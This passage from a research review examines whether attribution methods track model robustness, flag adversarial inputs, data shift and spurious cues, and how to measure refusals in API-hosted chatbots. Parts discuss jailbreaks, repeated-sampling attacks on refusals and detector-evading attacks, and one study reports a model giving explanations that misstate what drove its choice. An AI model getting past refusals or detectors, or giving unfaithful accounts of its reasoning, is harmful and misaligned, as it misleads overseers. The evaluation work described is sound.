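They acknowledge that the index is best suited to describing one model, and one of their own results shows why. When they measured drift with Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's ESI was 0.176 and the random forest's was 0.093, so XGBoost looked more stable even though its SHAP values had drifted about ten times as far. The comparison of drift is also doubtful, because TreeSHAP explains XGBoost's output in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. They still suggest using the ESI to choose between models.

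If we still take the index at face value, most of its conflict with robustness disappears when Square Attack replaces ZOO. The random forest has the higher ESI on all four datasets, and it is also more robust to Square Attack on three of them, though only narrowly on NF-ToN-IoT. On UNSW-NB15 it is less robust. The difference in ESI between the two models is also noisy. Across five random seeds, it averaged 0.125 on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of 0.087, and on NF-ToN-IoT it was well within the noise. The ZOO failure is much better established, since it recurred on every dataset with little variation between seeds. It is a good reason to distrust a gradient-estimating attack on tree models, but it is little evidence about whether stable explanations go with robust predictions.

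### A correlation of zero

*TriGuard* (Mahato, Poudel and Dhungana, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.00 between explanation drift and adversarial error across networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, its drift score compares two integrated-gradients explanations of the same image, one computed from a black baseline and the other from a blurred copy of the image. The score therefore measures how much the explanation depends on the choice of baseline, not how much it changes between neighbouring inputs.

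The robustness figures are also suspect. A small convolutional network misclassifies 28% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its listed adversarial error is only 0.40%. An attack can't make a network that much more accurate. The column probably contains accuracy under attack, which should be near zero when the networks have no proper defence and the attack's cap is 0.3. If so, almost all the networks misclassify nearly every attacked image, and robustness varies too little for drift to correlate with it meaningfully.

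The correlation of 0.00 also depends on a single network, and it rises to 0.58 when MobileNetV3 on MNIST is left out. If the column is mislabelled, 0.58 would mean that networks with more drift tend to be more robust. Mahato and colleagues also report two different drift values for the small MNIST network trained without their added penalty, 2.93 in one table and 16.64 in another. These problems make their result weak evidence for or against a link.

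### Flip rates in language models

The largest comparison for text appears to show the opposite of the expected pattern. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text and label it. They also tested four decoders, which generate text one token at a time: Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. For the decoders, they calculated label probabilities from next-token predictions.

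They took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review snippets (SST-2), news items (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). They altered every text in six ways, each at three levels of severity: swapping characters, deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling words, and translating the text into German and back. With six models, this made 64,800 cases. They used occlusion to explain each model's prediction before and after the change.

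The most important word changed in 47.0% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders, yet the encoders kept the same label more often. BERT's label stayed the same in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in all cases, compared with 96.1% to 98.5% for the decoders. Among the decoders, the largest had the most stable explanations and the most stable labels. An evaluator who used explanation stability to predict label stability would therefore have correctly ranked the largest decoder above the smaller ones, but would also have ranked the decoders above the encoders, which is wrong.

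None of these changes came from an attacker, so label consistency here doesn't measure adversarial robustness. The encoders are also much smaller, at 110 and 125 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and architecture.

The flip rates themselves may be misleading for two reasons. Both are inferences from the published formula, and the code might work differently.

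The formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If "superb" is the fourth word of a review and someone deletes the second, "superb" moves to third place and the formula counts a flip, although the explanation hasn't changed. If the top word is equally likely to be anywhere and we delete k other words at random, the chance that at least one of them came before it is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one deletion and 80% for four. The encoders' flip rate under word deletion was 83.4%, about what this effect alone would produce with five deletions. Shuffling also moves words, and the encoders' flip rate under it was 69.2%. Replacing words with synonyms leaves most positions unchanged, and the flip rate was only about 3%.

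This account doesn't explain two other results by itself. Translating a text into German and back should also move words around, but the encoders' flip rate was again about 3%. That is surprisingly low even if the code compares words, unless the translation barely altered the texts. The decoders' flip rate under word deletion was only 19.8%, which is far too low if their top words were spread evenly through the text.

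Ties could explain the decoders' low rate. If a model is so certain of a label that rounding hides the effect of every word, all the importances are zero. Zhang and colleagues give choosing the leftmost word as an example of how they break such ties. The same thing happens after the text changes, so the formula compares position 1 with position 1 and records a stable explanation. Even if the code compares words instead of positions, the first word will usually be the same. Counting the tied explanations for each model would show how often this happens.

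Zhang and colleagues recalculated the flip rates using only cases in which the label stayed the same. BERT's rate fell from 47.5% to 47.1%, and that of the smallest Qwen model from 14.7% to 12.5%. Changed labels therefore don't cause most of the flips, but both problems with the formula remain. A deletion can move the top word without changing the label. Near-certain predictions are also the least likely to change label, so excluding changed labels probably raises the share of ties. The decoders also did better when the top five words were compared, but that doesn't rule out ties either. If every word tied, the top five would probably be the first five words both times.

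RoBERTa's perfect label consistency is another reason for caution. Its labels never changed on any dataset, even after a fifth of the words were deleted, but a classifier that gave every text the same label would also be perfectly consistent. The basic versions of BERT and RoBERTa can't classify sentiment or topics until someone trains a final layer for the task, and Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for either model on these datasets. If that layer was untrained, both models' explanations would be mostly noise.

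These doubts matter in practice because Zhang and colleagues recommend decoders to companies that need consistent explanations for auditors. They estimate that explaining decisions this way costs 64 times as much with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter decoder as with BERT, and 636 times as much with the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Stability depends on the explanation method

Even a carefully measured stability score may depend on the explanation method as well as the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper for ICML, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compare stability to statistical significance, which is meaningless unless the researcher names the test. They want researchers to check stability claims with several explanation methods or limit the claims to the method they used.

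Their evidence comes from three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays. They used two gradient-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to explain each network's decisions at two stages of training, first when only the final layer had learned the task and again after training had adjusted the rest of the network. At each stage they marked the image regions with the highest attributions, then divided the area marked both times by the area marked at least once. This measures stability under further training, not under changes to the input. They included only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

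| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranks above it under Grad-CAM++. The order reverses largely because Elangovan and Ting gave rare conditions more weight. Tuberculosis makes up only 4.2% of the test images but accounts for over half of each average. Without the weights, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which they class as negligible. Within individual diagnoses, the order of the two networks changes only for pneumonia and stays the same for healthy lungs, COVID-19, tuberculosis and lung opacity.

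ResNet50V2 also comes last under both methods, so the network clearly affects stability too, and the paper's title overstates the case. The study covers three networks, one kind of image and two closely related explanation methods, which is enough to show that a ranking may reverse, but not how often it does. Elangovan and Ting didn't test occlusion, LIME or SHAP, the methods available to a black-box evaluator.

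Other studies support their narrower claim that a stability score should be reported with the name of its explanation method. Huang and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave more stable explanations on MNIST than multiplying the gradient by the input. Zhang and colleagues compared two black-box methods on BERT, using 180 cases from the film-review snippets. The most important word changed in 58.9% of cases with occlusion and 74.4% with LIME.

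## Can explanations flag the inputs or data on which a model will fail?

Explanations can also help an evaluator look for failures within a single model. Comparing robustness scores across models is difficult because the models' outputs may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to robustness. A detector avoids this problem by comparing explanations of different inputs to the same model and flagging the unusual ones. Researchers have built such detectors for adversarial images and network traffic. Others have used explanations to detect changes in a model's data or to find misleading cues the model has learned.

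### Detecting adversarial inputs

Building a detector usually takes five steps:

1. Attack the model to collect adversarial inputs, and set aside some normal ones.
2. Compute an attribution for every input.
3. Summarise each attribution in one number, such as its spread, or train a small classifier on the whole attribution.
4. Set a threshold that flags an acceptable share of normal inputs, such as 5%. This share is the false-alarm rate.
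5. On new inputs, measure the false-alarm rate again, along with the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 98% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. It then raises about 500 false alarms for every attack it catches.

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) use leave-one-out attributions, a form of occlusion that sets one pixel value at a time to zero. They noticed that these attributions are more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. Their simplest detector flags an image if the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its attributions is too wide. It needs only class probabilities, but takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR image, one for the original and one for each of its 3,072 values.

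Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region near the decision boundary. Low confidence may be a simpler explanation. For the logistic classifier from the discussion of temperature, with T = 1, the ℓ1 norm of the probability gradient is 0.71 at a logit of 4 and 10 at the decision boundary. An attack that starts at a logit of 4 and stops as soon as the label flips therefore ends where the norm is about 14 times larger. If the attack continues to a logit of −4, the norm falls back to 0.71 and no longer distinguishes the attacked image from the original.

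Yang and colleagues report that the simple detector does perform poorly when adversarial images vary in confidence. Their full method, ML-LOO, therefore also computes attributions for neurons in the network's hidden layers and combines their spreads in a logistic regression. An evaluator with only black-box access can't use this version.

The ML-LOO paper tested its detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 1,000 adversarial images per attack. The table gives the detection rates for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate. For the last column, the detector was trained only on images from the CW attack.

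| Attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on CW |
|---|---|---|
| CW | 98% | 98% |
| DeepFool (seeks the nearest decision boundary) | 96% | 96% |
| Boundary Attack (uses only labels) | 99% | 97% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 82% | 91% |
| FGSM | 99% | 14% |

ML-LOO transfers well from CW to three other attacks, but detects only 14% of FGSM images. FGSM is an exception to Yang and colleagues' claim that ML-LOO has a significantly higher detection rate than three rival detectors when false alarms are rare, since all three rivals do slightly better, at 17% to 22%.

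The attack's confidence matters just as much. After training on CW images of mixed confidence, ML-LOO caught 94% of high-confidence images but only 21% of low-confidence ones, again with 5% false alarms. The low-confidence images are probably the same CW images as in the table, where ML-LOO caught 98%, because a rival detector gets identical scores on both sets. If so, changing the training attacks was enough to make ML-LOO miss most of the images it had caught before.

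Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random normal one. A detector with a high AUC can still have a low detection rate at the thresholds people would use. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 against CW attacks but caught only 7% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) train a small neural network to tell normal from adversarial images using SHAP values. They compute these values for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer, so the method needs the weights. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the layer's 64 neurons and ten classes give 640 values per image. They report an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, against attacks that included FGSM, PGD and CW.

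The detector's AUCs barely changed, to 0.965 and 0.973, on attacks it hadn't trained on. But the same algorithm with a different norm counted as a different attack, so the detector could have trained on one version of an attack and been tested on another. These results may therefore overstate how well it would handle an entirely new method.

A more recent detector, from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025), trains without any examples of attacks. The paper uses records of network traffic from 105 connected devices and explains a classifier of malicious traffic with DeepSHAP, which needs the model's internals. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, on the SHAP values of unaltered records. The detector flags a new record if the reconstruction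 error is above the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation records.

The detector's reported error rates are low. It flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered records and missed 52 of 10,000 altered with FGSM, 96 altered with DeepFool and none altered with PGD. An adversarially trained detector with the same architecture flagged 265 unaltered records and missed 1,023 altered with FGSM, 3,351 with DeepFool and 790 with PGD.

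There are reasons to be cautious about Sharma and colleagues' results, though. They list identical average SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool across all 39 features, although the two attacks work very differently, so at least one column is probably wrong. According to their formula, they also trained the detector only on malicious traffic. An attacker evades the classifier by making malicious traffic look harmless, so the detector would have to find it among traffic that really is harmless. If the unaltered test records were all malicious too, the 0.45% false-alarm rate doesn't measure how often the detector would flag harmless traffic.

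They also don't test whether a detector could do as well without explanations. *FeatureLens* (2025) reports high accuracy at detecting adversarial images using 51 statistics of the image, such as its frequencies and textures, without querying the model. An attribution-based detector should at least beat this kind of baseline, since explanations require far more computation.

### Attackers who know about the detector

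None of the three attribution-based studies tested attacks designed to evade the detector as well as fool the model. Fidel and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and note that they would be difficult because the SHAP computation isn't differentiable. This hinders gradient attacks, but an attacker could use random search instead, keeping only changes that also lower the detector's score. Fidel and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detectors.

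*GraphRectify* (2026) proposes a detector but also warns that attackers can often bypass detectors that seem reliable against ordinary attacks. Its final evaluation therefore uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Without such a test, a detection rate applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

For one kind of model, a proof can replace this test. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) studies classifiers that take a vote among many predictions, each made from a random group of features. An attacker who changes a few features can affect only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. The attacker must change enough of those votes to change the overall answer, which makes the altered features important to the new answer. The method can therefore guarantee that it will rank some of the altered features among the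 most important, provided the attacker alters no more than a stated number. The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary networks.

A successful detector doesn't make the model itself more robust. Suppose attacks fool a model on every image, and a detector catches 98% of the attacks. The model's robust accuracy is still zero, although only 2% of the attacks go undetected. The 2% figure applies only to attacks like those used to test the detector.

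Detection rates can't rank models by robustness because they measure how different attacked inputs look from normal ones, not how hard it is to attack the model successfully. A more robust model might even have a lower detection rate, if the larger changes needed to fool it made the explanation resemble that of a normal image from another class.

### Changes in the data

A model can also fail without an attack, because its data has changed. Its owner may not notice, because new data often arrives without correct labels. The usual checks compare the distribution of new inputs or outputs with the old one. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare distributions of SHAP values instead. They compute these values for held-out data from the original source and for the new data, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier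 does no better than chance, so it detects no explanation shift. If it can tell them apart, its coefficients show which features' SHAP values changed.

Because SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, two inputs with different predictions must differ in at least one SHAP value. But SHAP values can also differ when the predictions are the same. Suppose a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In new data the features swap ranges, so the distribution of the predictions stays the same. Both features originally had SHAP values between −0.5 and 0.5, but in the new data the first feature's are between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second's are between −1.5 and −0.5.

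The table compares the tests on this example and two others from the paper.

| Change in the data | Testing each input feature | Testing the outputs | Testing SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features swap ranges | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Two features become correlated | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| A feature that the model ignores shifts | Raises a false alarm | Stays silent | Stays silent |

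Only the SHAP test gets all three right, but its result depends on the model. In the second example, Mougan and colleagues use a model that has learned to multiply the two features. If a linear model treats its features as independent, each feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, so a new correlation would not change how each feature's SHAP values are distributed.

They also tested the method on US census records. A model trained on 2014 data from California predicted whether people commuted for more than 20 minutes. In the 2018 data, the detector found the smallest shift in California and the largest in Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most. They ranked places by how well the detector could separate the data, so the ordering, though plausible, doesn't show where the model lost the most accuracy.

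Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy. It also can't detect concept shift, in which the correct answers change for the same inputs. If the pandemic changed what people bought but not the customer records a model receives, the model's predictions and explanations would stay the same while its accuracy fell. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that performance can't be estimated without labels unless one makes further assumptions.

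Monitoring attributions can also produce false alarms. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) notes that Amazon's and Google's monitoring tools treat changes in attributions as possible signs of worse performance. It also warns against assuming that accuracy has changed whenever an important feature shifts, because the model may be robust to that shift.

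The census experiment used TreeSHAP, which needs access to the model's internals. An evaluator without that access could use Kernel SHAP, but at 1,000 queries per explanation, explaining 10,000 records would take 10 million queries. Mougan and colleagues studied only tabular data and left images and text as an open question.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A model may fail on new data because it learned a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't already suspect a spurious cue.

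They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some networks, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

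They then compared each explanation with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a visual similarity score, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives results for images with the tag. The first number in each pair is for networks that rely on the tag, and the second is for normal networks.

| Attribution method | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
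| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The explanations highlight the tag when a network relies on it, but they often highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't, so a highlighted tag gives little reason to conclude that the network depends on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matches the ideal explanation better for the normal network than for the one that relies on the tag. All four methods had trouble revealing reliance on the blurred background, even to an evaluator who knew about it.

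An evaluator who doesn't suspect the cue may examine only images that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared explanations of such images from networks that relied on the tag with those from normal networks. They conclude that the explanations don't reveal the problem. But for three of the four methods, the similarities were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or barely above weak on their own scale, so the explanations evidently did differ. It's unclear how much of this difference came from the tag, because explanations from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. An evaluator also rarely has a normal version of the network to compare with.

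*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the same comparison and argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. But even if the two sets of explanations differ measurably, a person looking at one network may not recognise what is wrong.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad explanations, or the training images that most influenced the prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious cues.

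Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the classifier that relied on a cue. Its median rating was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. After a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. SmoothGrad may have helped a little even without a warning, since the median was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the flawed one. Showing influential training images didn't help, since both classifiers had a median of 3.

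These findings don't transfer directly to an evaluator with black-box access. The four attribution methods all use gradients, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't test occlusion, LIME or SHAP. Occlusion might raise fewer false alarms, because it gives the tag no importance if covering it leaves the output unchanged. But it wouldn't help an evaluator who never looked at an image with a tag.

An audio experiment has the same limitation. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training recordings of an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper concludes that they would expose the problem to someone unaware of it. But that person would need to examine a recording with a cough in it. The explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance,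 so it might not be obvious which model was flawed.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) searches a model's weights for spurious correlations and names them. This doesn't require examples that reveal the correlations, but it does require access to the weights. An evaluator who can only query the model but already suspects a cue can use the check that Adebayo and colleagues applied to their own networks, which adds the cue to images from other classes and counts how often the model's answer changes. The check takes two queries per image, needs only the predicted labels, and directly measures reliance on the cue.

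## What changes when the model is a language model behind an API?

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, whereas a chatbot takes text and returns text, which often varies even when the prompt is the same. The company that runs the chatbot may also add instructions that outsiders can't see, or replace the model without telling anyone. An evaluator can still compute attributions, but must first choose a way to turn answers into numbers and then pay for enough repeated queries to average out the randomness. Language models can also explain their own answers in words, which is a different kind of evidence from attributions.

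### What doesn't carry over from images

The argument that small gradients indicate robustness depends on the changes to the input being very small. Text can't be changed by a small amount, such as the 8/255 often used for image pixels, because an attacker can only insert, delete or swap whole characters or words. The size of the minimal perturbation is therefore the number of edits.

Attacks on chatbots also often add text. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do something it normally refuses, might wrap the request in a story. An attribution covers only the words already in the prompt. A model therefore gets a perfect brittle-score when it refuses a dangerous request no matter which sentences the evaluator removes, even if one extra paragraph would make it comply.

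Chatbots usually have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator puts in front of the user's text. An outside evaluator can't remove parts of it, so the attributions describe the model and its instructions together. If the system prompt alone is enough to cause a refusal, the user's sentences all get attributions near zero. The same model might behave differently in another company's product.

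One explanation can take hundreds of queries, and the provider may update the model without notice before they are finished. The evaluator may then mistake the effect of the update for the effect of removing a sentence. Sending the full and shortened prompts in random order prevents this. To detect updates, the evaluator can also save the model's answers to a fixed set of questions and later check whether a classifier can tell them from new answers.

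Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, show that such classifiers can work very well. After each answer, they asked the model roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", and recorded the probability of "yes". A linear classifier trained on these probabilities distinguished GPT-4o-mini from three other models with an AUC of 0.998. It also distinguished Llama models with 16-bit weights from the same models with 32-bit weights, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99. This is surprising because the two versions should behave almost identically. The classifier may have picked up rounding in the probabilities.

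An API may return only some of those probabilities, or none. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, Sam and colleagues received values for only the five most likely tokens. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) accessed Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, through an interface that returned only text. Providers can change these limits at any time, so evaluators should record exactly what the interface returned during the test.

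An API may return some probabilities but not the ones the evaluator needs. To measure how removing a sentence from the prompt affects the original answer, the evaluator needs the probability of that same answer given the shortened prompt. An API that reports probabilities only for newly generated text can't provide this once the new answer differs from the original. A short list of likely tokens is enough for a one-word answer, as long as the word is on the list.

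### Computing an attribution for generated text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted occlusion, LIME and SHAP to generated text in a method called MExGen. It works as follows:

1. Send the full prompt and keep the answer.
2. Split the prompt into sentences or other units, and mark any fixed wording that doesn't need an attribution.
3. Remove or mask one or a few units at a time, and query the model with each altered prompt.
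4. Give each new answer a number for how close it is to the original answer.
5. Compute the units' attributions from these numbers, using occlusion or a cheaper variant of LIME or SHAP.
6. Split the most important sentences into phrases or words, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

If the evaluator can get the necessary probabilities, the number in step 4 is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens,

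$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x),$$

where x is the altered prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ are the tokens of the original answer. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the two texts. One option is to turn each text into a vector that represents its meaning and measure the angle between the vectors. Another is BERTScore, which matches up the words of the two texts by meaning. A third uses a separate model to judge whether one text follows from the other.

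The choice of score affects the attributions. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" share most of their words, so a similarity score could rate them as nearly identical, even though a safety evaluator needs to tell them apart. In MExGen's tests, attributions based on log-probabilities clearly differed from those based on text comparisons. Attributions using BERTScore were the closest to the log-probability ones, so BERTScore is a reasonable choice for summaries when probabilities aren't available. To study refusals, it is simpler to label each answer 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise.

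Working from sentences down to words saves many queries. C-LIME, MExGen's variant of LIME, uses a fixed number of queries per unit. At ten queries per unit, a prompt with 20 sentences of 15 words each would take 3,000 queries if the evaluator started with single words. Starting with sentences takes 200 queries. Splitting the two most important sentences into words then leaves 18 sentences and 30 words, which take another 480, for a total of 680.

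To check the attributions, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. They tested five combinations of model and dataset, covering summarization and answering questions about a passage. In all five, the parts C-LIME ranked highest had more influence on the output than those ranked highest by PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's default for text. C-LIME scored 14.7 to PartitionSHAP's 10.7 in its best case, and 31.7 to 30.7 in one of the closest.

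Plain occlusion, which takes only one query per unit, trailed C-LIME by only 0.3 to 1.3 points on the two smaller models. On Flan-UL2 the gap was about 3 points, and occlusion also did worse than PartitionSHAP. All three models are small or old by current standards, and the tests didn't involve refusals or attacks.

*EnsembleSHAP*, the method for systems that take a vote, needs only labels. Some researchers use such systems to defend against jailbreaks, basing each vote on a random part of the prompt. A unit's importance is the share of votes for the winning label among the samples that contain the unit, divided by the number of units. Applying LIME to the whole system could take a million queries (1,000 altered prompts with 1,000 votes each), but EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes the system has already collected.

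Suppose a prompt has five sentences, and each sample uses three of them. The model refuses in 80% of the samples that contain sentence A and 30% of those that don't, and the other four sentences make no difference. Sentence A appears in 60% of the samples, so the model refuses in 60% of samples overall. A's importance is the refusal rate in samples that contain it divided by the number of sentences, or 0.80/5 = 0.16. A also appears in half of the samples that contain any other given sentence, so the refusal rate in those samples is 55% and each of the other sentences gets 0.55/5 = 0.11.

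These values rank A correctly, but they are useless as a brittle-score. They are never negative and always add up to the winning label's vote share, so their average size is 0.60/5 = 0.12 no matter how the importance is spread among the sentences.

### An example with repeated samples

Suppose a chatbot receives a five-sentence request for advice on picking a lock, and refuses in 18 of 20 samples. The evaluator removes the sentence "My neighbour is away this week", and the chatbot refuses in 12 of 20. The sentence's attribution towards refusal is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, with a standard error of

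$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{20} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.13.$$

Newcombe's 95% confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this big in either direction would occur about 6% of the time if the sentence had no effect. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.10 would take about 130 samples of each version.

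The evaluator also has to decide which answers count as refusals. If 5% of refusals and 5% of other answers are mislabelled, the expected difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27. All five sentences' attributions share the same baseline, so if the 18 refusals were partly luck and the chatbot's true refusal rate for the full prompt is 80%, every attribution is 0.10 too high.

Like LIME's sampling noise, random answers inflate a score that averages absolute attributions. A chatbot that refuses 75% of the time whatever the prompt has true attributions of zero, but with 20 samples per version, the estimates have an average absolute value of about 0.11. A chatbot that always refuses gets exactly 0, so the first chatbot would appear more sensitive to its prompt, although the prompt doesn't affect how often either one refuses. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 samples per version.

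Randomness also changes the threat model, because an attacker can send the same prompt again. If the samples are independent, an attacker who sends the full prompt five times has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer, or 92% if the prompt leaves out the sentence about the neighbour. A claim that a chatbot resists some attack is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

### Explanations the model writes itself

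Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer takes only one query. The reply is just another output, so researchers check these self-explanations against the model's behaviour on other inputs.

One way to check robustness is to ask the model for its own minimal perturbation, the smallest edit to an input that would change its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tried this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The tasks were simple, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. Each had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could query all of them and find the true smallest edit.

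When asked for any edit that would change the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. o3's edits worked every time, but overshot the smallest sufficient change by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range of inputs on the three tasks. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually gave one too small to work, and the average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the edits matched a true minimum.

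Like an attack, an edit gives an upper bound on the minimal perturbation only if it works. An evaluator who trusted the models' "smallest" edits without testing them would usually think the models more fragile than they are. Testing an edit takes one more query, made in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the result.

Larger models are better at finding edits that change their answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues saw no clear benefit from greater ability, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters, and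 their task, finding the smallest edit, was harder.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence for an answer before editing it. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. So a prompt can make explanations look more sensible to readers while making them less accurate.

Self-explanations may be more useful for predicting the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted its answer for a similar patient. It did this with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers report the share of the possible improvement that the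 explanation delivers,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is the share of errors they corrected, 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so explanations helped for every model but left most of the errors uncorrected. Some of those errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6%, but even the best possible predictor would have scored only 77.8% on it.

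Most of this benefit doesn't require self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so explanations from outside models provided about 90% of the benefit. The remaining advantage of self-explanations was consistent across all five model families, which is evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

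Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of them led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures average usefulness and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The score also comes from settings in which the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasoning.

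Self-explanations help people too, according to *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), but how much they help depends on how researchers construct the second question.

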